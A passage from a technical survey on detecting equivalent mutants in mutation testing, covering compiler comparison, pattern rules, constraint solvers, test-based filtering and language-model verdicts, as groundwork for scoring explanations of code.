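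The 54% is probably higher than the 30% for C in large part because of AOIS, the operator that produced nearly all of the matches in the larger projects. The researchers used the same set of operators on the hand-labelled programs, and in all but one of the 105 mutants that Soot found there, the altered value never reached an output. Kushigian and colleagues did not use AOIS, and two-thirds of the equivalent mutants they labelled never alter the program's state. Of those 215 mutants, Soot found 11 (5%) and javac found 7 (3%).

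Soot is also non-deterministic, so it can produce different output files from the same input file. This can hide a match but is very unlikely to create a false one. When Kushigian and colleagues compared two full runs, the sets of mutants differed slightly, but their sizes differed by only one. A scoring method should still store the result for each mutant, or the same explanation could get a different score when it is scored again.

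### Ten rules for common patterns

Many of the equivalent mutants that Kushigian and colleagues labelled follow simple patterns. A tool could recognize 32% of the equivalent mutants from the syntax tree, which compilers build to represent the code's structure, and another 43% by following values through a single method. The remaining 25% require reasoning about objects elsewhere in memory.

The researchers turned common patterns into ten rules, which they call Equivalent Mutant Suppression (EMS). They added the rules to Major, their mutation tool, so that it never produces a mutant that matches a rule. The counts in the table come from a test on 1,193,633 mutants of 19 Java projects.

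| Rule | Example of a change it suppresses | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-library contracts | `list.size() > 0` becomes `list.size() != 0` | 1,796 |
| Loop bounds | `i < 10` becomes `i != 10` in a loop counting up from 0 | 1,562 |
| Mutually exclusive conditions | "or" becomes "not equal" between `a == 1` and `a == 2` | 1,488 |
| Shortcut in `equals` | Removing an early `return true` for an object compared with itself | 1,078 |
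| Unread initial values | A new starting value for a variable that the program overwrites before reading | 863 |
| Same constant | `ZERO` becomes `0` | 487 |
| Algebraic identities | `x * 1` becomes `x / 1` | 484 |
| Unreachable code | Any change inside `if (false)` | 460 |
| Useless control flow | Removing `return;` from the end of a method that returns nothing | 364 |
| Empty branches | A new condition for an `if` whose branches are both empty | 194 |

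The loop-bounds rule applies to a loop such as `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)`. It requires `i` to start at zero or below and increase by one each time. The limit must be a constant or a length, and the loop body must not change `i` or the limit. Under these conditions, replacing `<` with `!=` makes no difference, because `i` always reaches the limit exactly, where `i < 10` and `i != 10` both become false. M2 makes the reverse change in a similar loop, but its limit is the parameter `n`, which could be negative. A version of the rule for C would correctly not mark M2 as equivalent.

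The rule on standard-library contracts relies on guarantees about the behavior of Java's built-in functions. A list cannot have a negative number of elements, so testing whether its size is "greater than zero" or "not equal to zero" always gives the same result. `indexOf` returns a position in a string, or −1 if it finds nothing, so testing whether its result is "greater than −1" or "not equal to −1" also gives the same result. A programmer could break the guarantee by writing a collection that reports a negative size, but the researchers came across no such case.

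For unread initial values, take this code:

```java
int foo = 0;
if (c) { foo = 1; }
else   { foo = 2; }
```

Both branches overwrite `foo`, so changing the first 0 has no effect. EMS detects this using the Java compiler's existing check, which rejects any program that might read a local variable before assigning it a value. If the program would still pass this check without `foo`'s initial value, no code can read that value, so EMS suppresses mutations of it.

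### Comparing the rules with the compilers

On the 19 projects, EMS found 8,776 equivalent mutants, Soot 2,124 and javac 1,007. EMS found every mutant that javac found but missed 271 that Soot found. Most of these (222) change a value that the program never reads, in ways that EMS's rules are too conservative to cover. Together, EMS and Soot found 9,047 equivalent mutants.

EMS found 63 (29%) of the 215 labelled mutants. The researchers developed the rules by studying these same mutants, so this figure could overstate how well EMS works. However, based on the published counts, EMS suppressed 0.71% of mutants in the 12 projects not used to design the rules, compared with 0.78% in the other seven, so any overfitting seems slight.

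The percentages in these studies have different denominators. One column of the next table gives the share of all mutants that a method flagged as equivalent, and the other gives the share of hand-labelled equivalent mutants that it found.

| Study | Method | Flagged, of all mutants | Found, of labelled equivalent mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadakis and colleagues | gcc, C | 7.4% of 129,161 | 30% of 990 (other programs) |
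| Kintis and colleagues | gcc, C | 6.8% of 33,518 | 41% of 5,589 (same programs) |
| Kintis and colleagues | Soot, Java | 5.7% of 68,183 | 54% of 196 (other programs) |
| Kushigian and colleagues | Soot, Java | 0.18% of 1,193,633 | 5% of 215 (sample from 7 of the 19 projects) |
| Kushigian and colleagues | EMS, Java | 0.74% of 1,193,633 | 29% of 215 (same sample) |

EMS is also much faster than Soot because it does not have to compile every mutant. Kushigian and colleagues give the running time of EMS as both 325 seconds and 1.26 hours, but either is far less than the 2,938 hours of processor time that Soot needed, or about 9 seconds per mutant. Kintis and colleagues had reported less than 1.5 seconds per mutant, and Kushigian and colleagues could not explain the difference.

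Every mutant that EMS suppressed in the labelled set was equivalent, and the researchers checked most of the other suppressed mutants by hand. They have not formally proved the rules correct. The labels and the rule for `equals` also both rest on the assumption that the rest of the method would return "true" for an object compared with itself, so the labels could not reveal a mistake in that rule.

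Finding 29% of equivalent mutants helps only moderately under an all-or-nothing scoring rule. In the earlier example with 25 mutants and a 3% rate, it would raise a perfect explanation's calculated chance of passing from 47% to about 58%. Finding 5%, as Soot did, would raise it to about 48%.

Good pattern rules make subtle mutation operators more usable. For example, a tool with a loop-bounds rule can still change `a < b` to `a != b` and skip only the loops where the change has no effect.

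Mutants written by language models are harder to cover with pattern rules, because there is no fixed list of possible changes. Kushigian and colleagues looked briefly at µBERT, a tool that uses a language model to replace single tokens. In one case, µBERT changed `indexOf` to `lastIndexOf` in code that only tests whether an item is present, so the result of the test is always the same. A new rule could catch this, but somebody has to notice each pattern first. Comparing compiled files can be applied to any kind of change, but it would miss this one unless the optimizer accounted for how the two functions are related.

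### What is available for Python

All 62 programs in the experiments by Khatib and colleagues were in Python, where compiler comparison is less effective. *An Extensible, Regular-Expression-Based Tool for Multi-Language Mutant Generation* (Groce, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) describes universalmutator, which applies the method to Python automatically. It compiles each mutant and discards any whose compiled code matches that of the original or an earlier mutant. In the paper's example, a program for a balanced search tree, it kept 799 mutants and discarded 17 as redundant, or 2% of those that compiled. This figure combines equivalent and duplicate mutants. Nobody labelled the 799 by hand, so it is unknown how many equivalent mutants remained.

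Many probably would, because the standard Python compiler does little beyond folding constants and dropping some code that can never run. It generally keeps an assignment even if nothing reads the value, so a changed initial value like the one in the Java example would still show up as a difference. It also can't simplify `x * 1`, because `x` might be an object with its own definition of multiplication. Compiled Python files also record positions in the source code, which a comparison has to ignore.

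Pattern rules look more promising, although Kushigian and colleagues tested theirs only on Java. The rule about lengths would be safer in Python, where `len` raises an error rather than return a negative length. The rule for unread initial values would need its own analysis, since the Python compiler does not check that a variable has a value before the program reads it. The rule for loop bounds would apply less often, because a typical Python loop, such as `for i in range(n)`, has no comparison to mutate.

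Where the same tasks exist in several languages, as in HumanEval-X, another option is to score explanations of the C++ versions and use gcc.

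## Proving equivalence with constraint solvers

Compiler comparison and pattern rules detect particular reasons why a change makes no difference. A constraint solver instead searches for an input on which the original and the mutant give different results. If it proves that no such input exists, the mutant is equivalent.

The usual choice is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as the widely used Z3. As *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains, an SMT solver takes a logical formula about integers, arrays or bit-vectors (whole numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, as a processor stores them) and looks for values that make the formula true. It reports "sat" (satisfiable) and returns the values if it finds them, or reports "unsat" if it can prove that none exist.

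### Turning two programs into one formula

A tool first translates both programs into formulas that share the same input. It then adds the condition that the outputs differ and passes everything to the solver. Three things can happen:

- Sat: the solver returns an input that separates the two programs. Running both programs on that input should kill the mutant.
- Unsat: the programs are equivalent, as far as the formulas describe them.
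- Unknown, or no result within the time limit: the mutant stays unresolved.

*Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models* (2026) describes a project that chose a formal verification tool because two of its possible results are useful. One provides a new test, and the other shows why no test can exist.

Short programs without loops are the easiest to translate. For the mutant of Mirian-Hosseinabadi's program that finds the smaller of two numbers, the formula requires that minVal = A and that exactly one of B < A and B < minVal is true. These conditions contradict each other, so the result is unsat.

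Most programs also change the values of their variables, which a formula cannot do. Nica and Wotawa (2012), in *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection*, therefore rename a variable at every assignment, so `i` becomes `i_1`, `i_2` and so on. After an `if`, an extra formula selects the value from whichever branch the program took.

Someone also has to decide which outputs to compare. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) notes that its users must define by hand, for each pair of programs, which states count as equal. The choice matters for M1, which returns the same number as the original but leaves `i` one higher. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) compares every variable that reaches the end of the program, which is stricter than comparing observable behaviour, so M1 would not be equivalent under that rule. If the aim is to score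 explanations of behaviour, the formula should compare only what a caller can observe.

### A proof for M2

Loops are harder because the number of passes depends on the input. The standard solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. The proof below was derived for this example and is not a published result.

M2 replaces `i != n` with `i < n` in the loop condition. With the assumption `n >= 0` and the invariant `i <= n`, the solver has to rule out three situations.

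| What the proof needs | What the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The invariant is true at the start | *i* = 0, *n* ≥ 0 and *i* > *n* | Unsat |
| Each pass keeps it true | *i* ≤ *n*, *i* ≠ *n* and *i* + 1 > *n* | Unsat |
| The two loop conditions agree | *i* ≤ *n*, and exactly one of *i* ≠ *n* and *i* < *n* is true | Unsat |

The first is impossible because zero cannot be greater than a number that is at least zero. The second is impossible because a whole number that is at most *n* but not equal to it is at most *n* − 1, so adding one cannot take it past *n*. The third would require *i* to be greater than *n*, which the invariant excludes.

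Both functions start with `i` at 0 and the same characters. Whenever `i` is the same in both, they make the same decision about entering the loop, read the same character, and either both stop or both add one to `i`. `i` therefore stays the same in both until they return the same number, and neither can run forever while the other finishes.

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule for proving a property of a single loop. Its first two requirements are the same as those here, and its third is that the invariant must imply the desired result once the loop has ended. When comparing two loops, the third requirement is instead that their loop conditions agree.

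Without the assumption about `n`, the first check fails, for example when `n` is −1. This shows that the invariant no longer holds, but not that the programs return different results. When `n` is −1, M2 returns 0 immediately, and the original also returns 0 if the first character is not a space. To find a difference, a solver working on the whole function would have to produce a negative length and an array that starts with a space. For example, if `n` is −1 and the array contains a space followed by "a", the original returns 1 and M2 returns 0.

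The function does not rule out a negative `n`, so the assumption that `n` is non-negative needs support from elsewhere, such as the documentation or the callers. If the assumption is justified, M2 can be removed along with M1, and the correct explanation scores 2/2.

### Why a bounded result is not a proof

No method can find a suitable invariant for every loop. Many tools therefore use bounded model checking, which copies the loop body a fixed number of times and checks only the runs that stay within that limit. As *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) explains, an "unsat" result then covers only the executions the tool has modelled. Those executions depend on the loop limit and on any simplified models used in place of other functions.

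Suppose a mutant of the C function declares `i` as an `unsigned char`, which can hold only 0 to 255. Given 300 spaces and `n` equal to 300, the original returns 300. The mutant counts to 255, goes back to 0 and never finishes. A tool that allows at most five passes through the loop would find no difference between the two.

A higher limit might not help either. This mutant either returns the right number or hangs, so a tool that compares only finished runs will find no difference at any limit. Yet "it counts the spaces at the start of the first n characters" is false of a function that hangs, and a good explanation should rule out this mutant.

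*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "full equivalence" for two versions that finish on the same inputs and return the same outputs. The paper's own tool covers only inputs on which both versions finish, and the paper states that the tool's guarantee excludes changes that make a program run forever. A scoring method that relies on such a proof needs a separate check for mutants that hang.

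### Where the formulas can be wrong

A solver checks formulas translated from the code, so its result can be wrong if the translation is inaccurate. For example, a mutant might replace the condition `x + 1 > x` with `true`. For whole numbers in Python, which have no upper limit, the two are equivalent. In Java, adding one to the largest `int` gives a negative number, so the original condition is false for that value. A tool that translates Java's `int` values into ordinary mathematical integers would miss this case and wrongly report the mutant as equivalent.

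Floating-point numbers cause similar trouble. In exact arithmetic, `(a + b) + c` equals `a + (b + c)`, but computers round after each addition, so the results can differ in the last digits. Several of the newer tools don't support programs with floating-point numbers.

When a program calls another function, the solver needs either a description of what that function does or a cautious substitute. A common substitute is an uninterpreted function, which is constrained only to return the same result whenever it gets the same arguments. M3 calls `isspace`, and without further constraints the solver could use a version of `isspace` that rejects ordinary spaces. It might then return a space followed by "a" as an input that separates M3 from the original, although both actually return 1. Running the two programs exposes this mistake. With an accurate description of `isspace`, the solver could return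 a tab instead.

The same lack of information can block a proof. To prove that µBERT's `lastIndexOf` mutant is equivalent, a solver must be given the fact that `indexOf` and `lastIndexOf` return −1 in exactly the same cases.

The comparison must also cover memory that outlives the function. In *Faultless*, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026) compare the returned values, the memory that a caller can reach through the return value or the arguments, and the calls each function makes. Matching calls must have the same arguments and happen under the same conditions. This rule can miss equivalent functions, since different sequences of calls can have the same effect, but it avoids calling two functions equivalent when one changes something the other does not.

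Running a proposed input can show that a claimed difference is false, but no single run can confirm a proof of equivalence. A false proof removes a mutant that should have counted, so an explanation that wrongly accepts that mutant is not penalized.

### Results on real mutants

Nica and Wotawa tested their method on Java programs of 13 to 382 lines. Their tool, EqMutDetect, used the MINION constraint solver, unrolled loops between two and five times, and stopped after five minutes. It did not handle procedure calls or recursion. The full algorithm increases the loop limit and tries again when it finds no difference, but the version they tested left this step out.

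If the solver finds an input that separates the two programs, and that input does not exceed the loop limit, the programs definitely differ. If it finds none, they are only "potentially equivalent". The tool classified 1,341 of the largest program's 2,038 mutants as potentially equivalent, but none of the 91 mutants of a coffee machine program.

For versions of the benchmark program tcas, Nica and Wotawa's table gives an average of 137 equivalent mutants out of 226, or 61%, but the text gives about 40%. One of these figures may be the share that was not equivalent. Either is far above the 2.97% median, perhaps partly because the mutation tool inserted extra operators, as AOIS does. Nica and Wotawa report no manual check of the flagged mutants, so we can't tell from their counts how many equivalent mutants a solver really finds.

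Later work concentrated on finding inputs that separate a mutant from the original. *Killing Stubborn Mutants with Symbolic Execution* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2020) presents SEMu, a tool for C programs. Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of actual values and records the conditions under which it takes each path. Given a path through the original and a path through the mutant, SEMu can use the solver to search for an input that makes each program take its path and produces different outputs.

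Their example shows why the solver query has to include the output. When the input x is negative, the original copies it into a variable and later adds one to that variable if it is still negative. The mutant stores x + 1 instead of x. For x = −2, the original returns −1 and the mutant returns 0. For x = −1, the mutant's variable is already 0, so the mutant skips the later addition and both programs return 0. A solver asked only for an input that makes the two programs' states differ could return −1, which does not kill the mutant.

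The researchers generated 172,919 mutants of 47 programs from Coreutils, a collection of basic Unix tools. Compiler comparison removed 102,612 of them as equivalent or duplicate. The developers' tests and tests from KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, left 26,278 survivors. The researchers then ran SEMu for up to two hours per program to kill as many of these as possible.

The researchers measured success against 529 reference mutants killed by tests from KLEE or any of SEMu's 128 configurations. The selected configuration killed a median of 37.3% of these mutants per program. A simpler strategy designed only to alter the program's state killed 17.2%, and KLEE alone killed 0%. These medians cover the 36 programs in which at least one method killed a stubborn mutant.

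The 37.3% is therefore a share of mutants already known to be killable, and does not indicate how many of the 26,278 survivors were equivalent. SEMu also saves time by exploring only some of the paths after a mutation. The selected configuration keeps a random quarter of the branches at each checkpoint, so failing to kill a mutant does not prove that the mutant is equivalent. Mutants that SEMu kills are no longer suspected of being equivalent, so they can count in full in scoring. *Fuzzing-based Mutation Testing of C/C++ Software in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) still describes SEMu as the state of the art, and reports that two other constraint-based tools have no available prototypes.

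### Letting a language model propose the proof

Finding an invariant is often the hardest part of a proof, but checking one is routine, so several recent tools have a language model suggest an invariant and a solver check it. A wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, as long as the solver and the translation are correct.

Wei and colleagues check whether a proposed invariant is true and whether the desired result follows from it. In their example, `x > 0` passes the first check but fails the second, because it is too weak to prove that `x` never equals 700. The statement that `x` leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 is strong enough, because 700 leaves no remainder. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with Z3, in which a reasoning model proposes invariants until one passes.

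So far, the suggestions have been more useful for saving time than for solving new problems. Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 C programs. With a 60-second limit, the best model helped solve 21 programs that the ordinary verifier could not, but with a 500-second limit, no model helped with more than one such program.

Charalambous and colleagues instead have the model propose a contract, which states what a function requires and what it guarantees. Without contracts, their tool reached a verdict on only 70 of 272 pairs of C programs from a deliberately difficult collection, and it ran out of time or hit an error on the rest. It never declared two programs equivalent when they differed, and it found nine pairs that the collection had wrongly labelled equivalent.

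Adding contracts raised the number of verdicts to between 102 and 106, depending on the model. However, the 7 to 11 additional correct verdicts were all for programs that differed, and about 25 other verdicts were false alarms. Contracts therefore gave no new proofs of equivalence, which are needed to remove a false penalty.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to LLVM, a compiler framework that many languages use. Its tool, Trivet, has GPT-5.5 write either a proof or a counterexample, which the proof checker Lean verifies. Trivet settled 147 of 148 cases. It proved all of a set of 30 valid changes without loops, whereas the solver-based tool Alive2 proved 20 within two hours each. Trivet's proofs of these changes took an average of 11 minutes, while Alive2 took less than a second on the easy ones, so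 it makes sense to try a solver first.

Trivet could not handle the C function, though. It supports neither memory access nor floating-point numbers, and it accepts a loop only when the changed version has none, whereas a mutant usually keeps the loop. Faultless is a better match for loops because it pairs those in two C functions and checks that each pass has the same effect. It completed 90.1% of its checks on a collection of realistic functions in under a second. However, it analyzes each function without its callers, so it could not assume that `n` is at least 0. When it fails to find a proof, it reports only that it could not show equivalence, and the mutant remains unresolved.

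For Python, *FCP* (2026) translates part of the language into formulas for Z3. It was designed to check code against requirements, but the same translation could be used to compare a program with its mutant. The tool tests its translation by running it alongside the real code, on 1.36 million calls in one example, which guards against errors like the one `x + 1 > x` can cause. But it rejects code that uses floating-point numbers, regular expressions or calls to any other function. This would exclude many ordinary Python programs, including the multithreaded ones in the experiments by Khatib and colleagues.

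## Detecting differences by running tests

A solver needs the program translated into formulas, but a test needs only a program that runs. A single kill rules out equivalence if two conditions hold. The test must be deterministic, meaning that it gives the same result every time, and its input must be legal. (A call with `n` equal to −1 can kill M2, but this matters only if callers may pass a negative length.)

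A surviving mutant is harder to interpret because it may be equivalent, or the tests may be too weak. Schuler and Zeller (2012), in *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, point out that the tests may never run the changed code, may use inputs that do not trigger the fault, or may trigger it without checking the result closely enough. They found the last problem in XStream, a Java library that converts objects to XML. A mutant that replaced "or" with "and" added spurious entries to the XML. An existing test triggered this fault but still passed, and a stricter check in the same test was enough to kill the mutant.

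A test that runs every line of a program can therefore still miss differences. Calling the C function with two spaces followed by "ab", and `n` equal to 4, executes every line, but the original and all four mutants return 2, so this test kills none of them. The input "ab" kills M4, which returns 1 instead of 0. A tab followed by "a" kills M3.

To test whether a mutant is equivalent to the original, a tool can run both on the same input and compare what a caller can observe: returned values, changed arguments, printed text and errors. The original supplies the expected answer, so nobody has to write it by hand, and the tool can try thousands of generated inputs.

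As with a solver, the comparison should ignore internal values that no caller can see, such as the final value of `i` in M1. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) calls such hidden changes "failed error propagation" and notes that weak mutation testing, which looks only at the local state, counts these mutants as non-equivalent.

### How many random inputs are enough

Suppose a mutant gives a different output from the original on a share *p* of the inputs a generator produces. One random input misses the difference with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*.

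We get an upper bound on *p* by setting the probability to 5% and solving for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*N*. If 1,000 inputs show no difference, we can say with 95% confidence that the mutant differs on less than 0.3% of the inputs this generator produces.

The 95% describes the procedure, not the chance that the mutant is equivalent. Among 1,000 mutants that each differ from the original program on exactly 0.3% of inputs, about 50 would survive 1,000 random inputs. The bound does not cover inputs that the generator never produces.

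The chance that a test detects M3 depends heavily on the generator. Assume each input has eight characters and `n` is 8. M3 gives a different answer when the first character that is not a space is one of the other five whitespace characters. The table shows how often this happens for three generators.

| How the generator picks each character | Share of inputs that expose M3 | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of killing it |
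|---|---|---|
| Any of the 256 byte values, equally likely | 2.0% (5 in 255) | 152 |
| Half the time one of the six whitespace characters, otherwise a letter | 45% (5 in 11) | 5 |
| Printable characters only, such as letters, digits and spaces | 0% | No number is enough |

With the third generator, a million inputs would reveal no difference, and the bound would be 0.0003%. That bound would be correct for printable text, but M3 would return the wrong result for every string that starts with a tab.

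Coverage-guided generators make random changes to existing inputs and keep any input that reaches code no earlier input reached. This helps when a fault is only reached under an unusual condition, but it doesn't help with M3. A tab takes the same branch as a letter in the original and the same branch as a space in M3, so the generator won't keep an input just because it contains a tab.

Coverage guidance could help more with the mutant that stores `i` in a single byte and hangs on 256 leading spaces. Purely random bytes would almost never produce such an input. Some coverage-guided tools also record roughly how often each branch runs, so they would keep inputs with increasingly long runs of spaces and might eventually reach 256.

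### Keeping only the mutants that tests kill

The simplest way to use tests in a scoring method is to count only the mutants the tests kill. *POSTCONDBENCH* does this for formal postconditions. It contains 420 methods, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 open-source projects. Existing tests had to cover at least 90% of each method's lines, and average coverage is about 99%.

In building their benchmark, Zhang and Zhai discarded every mutant that passed all the tests or threw exceptions in normal use. They kept only methods with at least five remaining mutants. The final benchmark averages 26.6 mutants per Python method and 21.9 per Java method.

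Each method also has a reference set of postconditions that holds for the original and rules out all of its mutants. GPT-5-mini drafted these postconditions, and two experts improved the ones that missed a mutant. The reference set shows that a perfect score is possible. A scoring method for explanations could include a similar check that at least one good explanation rejects all of a program's mutants.

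When the experts could not write a complete set, they dropped either the method or the mutants that caused the problem. They dropped 87 of the 297 sampled Python methods and 24 of the 234 Java methods. Common reasons were that a check would use up data the program can read only once, take too long, or depend on parallel processes. English explanations do not have these limits, so the remaining methods are the ones that suit formal specifications.

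They also removed 45 individual mutants from the methods they kept, out of roughly 10,200:

| Reason for removal | Mutants |
|---|---|
| The change affects something a postcondition cannot see, such as logging or the length of a pause | 29 |
| The test reports a failure without showing whether a postcondition caused it | 9 |
| The check runs out of time | 3 |
| The mutant is correct, but the test demands one particular answer | 2 |
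| The check would have to call code that varies between tests and has side effects | 2 |

The two correct mutants come from `k_closest`, a function that returns the *k* points nearest to a given origin. It stores points in a heap, and one mutant sorts the heap's list fully instead of only arranging it as a heap. A sorted list is also a valid heap, so the function still returns the right points, but in a different order. The test failed because it checked for the original order. The explanation "returns the *k* closest points" fits both versions and would have lost a mark if the mutant had stayed.

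There may be more such cases than the two found among about 5,600 Python mutants, because the experts looked closely only at methods for which GPT-5-mini's postconditions had missed a mutant. For 135 of the 210 Python methods, these draft postconditions already ruled out every mutant. If a draft required one particular order, it would rule out a harmless reordering just as the strict test did, and the experts would have had no reason to check it.

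### The cost of discarding survivors

If the tests are sound, this filter removes every equivalent mutant, and a perfect explanation scores 100%. But it also removes every non-equivalent mutant that the tests miss, and these usually outnumber the equivalent ones. In *LLMorpheus*, 78% of the inspected survivors generated by the language model were not equivalent, so discarding all survivors would remove about 3.5 useful mutants for each equivalent one.

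The filter therefore discards stubborn mutants, which Titcheu Chekam and colleagues define as killable mutants that survive both the developers' tests and automatically generated tests. Whether a mutant counts as stubborn depends on how much testing someone has done. Stubborn mutants tend to involve corner cases, and earlier research links them with tests that reveal real faults.

The same corner cases distinguish a careful explanation from a shallow one. The next table shows the three explanations of the C function when the filter uses different tests. As before, the judge misses the difference between spaces and whitespace when checking the wrong explanation against the original.

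| Tests used | Mutants that count | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Literal restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | M1, M2, M3, M4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 4/4 |
| Spaces and letters only | M4 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| The same tests plus one with a tab | M3, M4 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 2/2 |

If no test contains a tab or other unusual whitespace, M3 survives and is excluded from scoring. The wrong explanation then ties with the correct one, and adding one such test separates them again. The literal restatement no longer beats the correct explanation but still ties with it, because it is accurate about both remaining mutants.

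Scoring only the mutants that the tests kill can hide a large difference between explanations. Take the earlier example of 1,000 mutants, of which 50 are equivalent and the tests kill 800. The other 150 survivors behave differently from the original code. Suppose a shallow explanation rejects the 800 killed mutants but accepts the rest. If every mutant counts, it scores 80% and a perfect explanation scores 95%. If only the killed mutants count, both score 100%. The filter removes the false penalty of 5 points, but also the real difference of 15 points between the two explanations.

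Zhang and Zhai show that their scores are stable when they use fewer mutants. GPT-5's completeness score was 0.262 with a random 80% of the mutants and 0.255 with all of them. However, they drew these samples from mutants that the tests had already killed, so the result cannot show how stubborn mutants would have affected the scores.

A better procedure is to test surviving mutants more thoroughly before discarding them. Generated inputs, solvers and tests written by a language model can all kill more of them, and any mutant killed this way can count again. It also makes sense to build inputs around the mutation itself, such as trying every character that `isspace` accepts for M3.

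### Guessing from changes in coverage

Schuler and Zeller looked for clues about the remaining survivors. They reasoned that a mutant that changes what happens elsewhere in a program is more likely to change the program's output too, even if no test has caught it yet.

They took 20 surviving mutants from each of seven Java programs. One programmer classified all 140 by hand, averaging about 14 and a half minutes each, and wrote a test to prove each difference. Of the 140, 63 (45%) were equivalent and 77 were not, with the equivalent share ranging from 25% to 70% across the programs. The overall share was much higher than the 15% that Kushigian and colleagues found among survivors in tested code, perhaps partly because more than half of the sample came from one operator that changes numerical constants, and 56% of that operator's survivors were equivalent.

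The researchers then recorded how often each statement ran during each test, for the original and every mutant. If any statement outside the mutated method ran a different number of times, they predicted that the mutant was not equivalent. This prediction was right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every survivor non-equivalent. It found 56% of the non-equivalent mutants.

Unchanged coverage is weaker evidence than changed coverage, and a poor reason to declare a mutant equivalent. These rounded percentages imply that about 57 of the 140 mutants changed the coverage, and about 14 of those were equivalent. Of the other 83, about 49 (59%) were equivalent, which is only modestly above the 45% in the whole sample.

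Mutants with a larger effect on coverage were more likely to be non-equivalent. In the quarter of flagged mutants with the greatest effect, 93% were not equivalent, although that is only about 13 of 14 mutants. Tracking the values that public methods returned as well as coverage detected slightly more of the real differences (61%) but lowered precision to 70%.

In Commons, a library of helper functions, none of the mutants that the method flagged as different was actually different. Several mutants disabled a cache, so the program built a new object on every call instead of reusing a stored one. This changed the coverage a great deal, but the program's methods still returned correct objects.

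For scoring explanations, coverage could help decide which surviving mutants to test first, but it is too unreliable to decide which ones should count. In its published form, it also can't help with a program that has only one function, because it ignores changes inside the mutated function.

### Survivors that still do the job

Asking only whether mutants are equivalent may even be too narrow. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2018), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, mutated 22 programs by randomly copying, deleting or swapping pieces of code that the tests execute. On average, 36.8% of the mutants still passed every test.

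Weak tests could explain much of this, so the researchers examined 35 surviving mutants of a bubble sort program whose ten tests covered all of its code. All 35 still met the specification, which was to print the input numbers in sorted order, separated by whitespace.

| What the mutation changed | Survivors | Effect outside the program |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace in the output | 12 | Slightly different output |
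| Internal variables that do not affect the result | 10 | Running time at most |
| Extra or redundant computation | 6 | Running time at most |
| A redundant condition | 3 | Running time at most |
| An explicit return value | 2 | Possibly a different return value |
| Unreachable code | 1 | None |
| An optimization, which it removed | 1 | Running time at most |

Schulte and colleagues say that at least 29 of the 35 are not equivalent, because they count changes in how the program runs. If only outputs count, 21 appear from the table to be equivalent and the other 14 near-equivalent, meaning here that their outputs differ only in details the specification leaves open. Either way, the explanation "it prints the numbers in sorted order" is correct for all 35.

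Discarding the survivors does no harm here, but trying to kill them would. A tool that compared outputs character by character would kill the 12 whitespace mutants, and a correct explanation would then lose marks for accepting them. Schulte and colleagues similarly warn that tests stricter than the specification may also fail correct programs in future. One short sorting program is not enough to show how common such survivors are, but it does show that more testing is not always an improvement.

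### Kills that do not count

An overly strict test produces the same false kill every time, but a flaky test produces false kills by chance. Because a flaky test can pass or fail on the same program, it can kill an equivalent mutant or even an exact copy of the original. Schuler and Zeller removed tests whose results depended on the order or number of runs. They also stripped memory addresses from returned objects before comparing the objects, because the addresses change between runs even when the data stay the same.

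Occasional test flakiness lets few equivalent mutants through the filter. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent, reliable tests kill 80% of the rest, and one further test fails at random in a fifth of its runs. That test would wrongly mark about 6 of the equivalent mutants as killed. Equivalent mutants would then make up 0.7% of the mutants kept for scoring, compared with 3% with no filter. Rerunning each failed test on both programs would reduce this further.

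An easy safeguard is to put unchanged copies of the original among the mutants. If a test kills a copy, either the test is unreliable or the comparison is too strict. Running the copies in separate processes also exposes some problems with unordered output, because Python can list the elements of a set of strings in a different order each time it starts. The safeguard would not have caught the problem with `k_closest`, which always returns its points in the same order even though nothing requires that order. In cases like this, the comparison has to ignore order.

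Programs that use random numbers need more care. *POSTCONDBENCH* describes a Java method that randomly corrupts messages. The test calls the method 1,000 times and checks that at least one message has changed, which is nearly certain but not guaranteed. Fixing the random seed makes such a test repeatable, but a mutant that only draws its random numbers in a different order may then give different output and look wrong.

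Tests need time limits because the only way to detect a mutant that hangs is to stop it. But a limit can also kill a mutant that is merely slow, such as one that bypasses a cache. A sensible precaution is to rerun the mutant with a much longer limit and, if it still does not finish, leave it unresolved unless someone can show that it never will.

Mistakes of this kind are easier to correct if the tool records which test killed which mutant. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Mutation Analysis via Natural Language Channel in Source Code*, call this record a kill matrix, with a row for each mutant and a column for each test. If a test is too strict, the matrix shows which mutants only that test killed, and these are counted as survivors again.

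Filling in the matrix requires many test runs, so Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict it from the names of tests and methods and the text of each mutation. On later versions of the same programs, the model was on average 39 times faster than running the tests, and its F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83. But the model predicts kills without observing any difference in behaviour, so the test still has to run before the mutant can safely count against an explanation.

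## Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent

A language model can give a verdict on mutants that tests and solvers leave unresolved. The code doesn't have to run or be translated into formulas, and the model can read most programming languages. But an "equivalent" verdict normally comes without evidence that anyone could check.

Researchers have tried four main set-ups:

- With a yes/no prompt, the model reads both programs and answers whether they are equivalent.
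- A prompt with worked examples first shows the model a few pairs along with the right answers.
- In a fine-tuned classifier, a model turns the code into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent it), and a small network trained on labelled pairs uses these to predict the answer.
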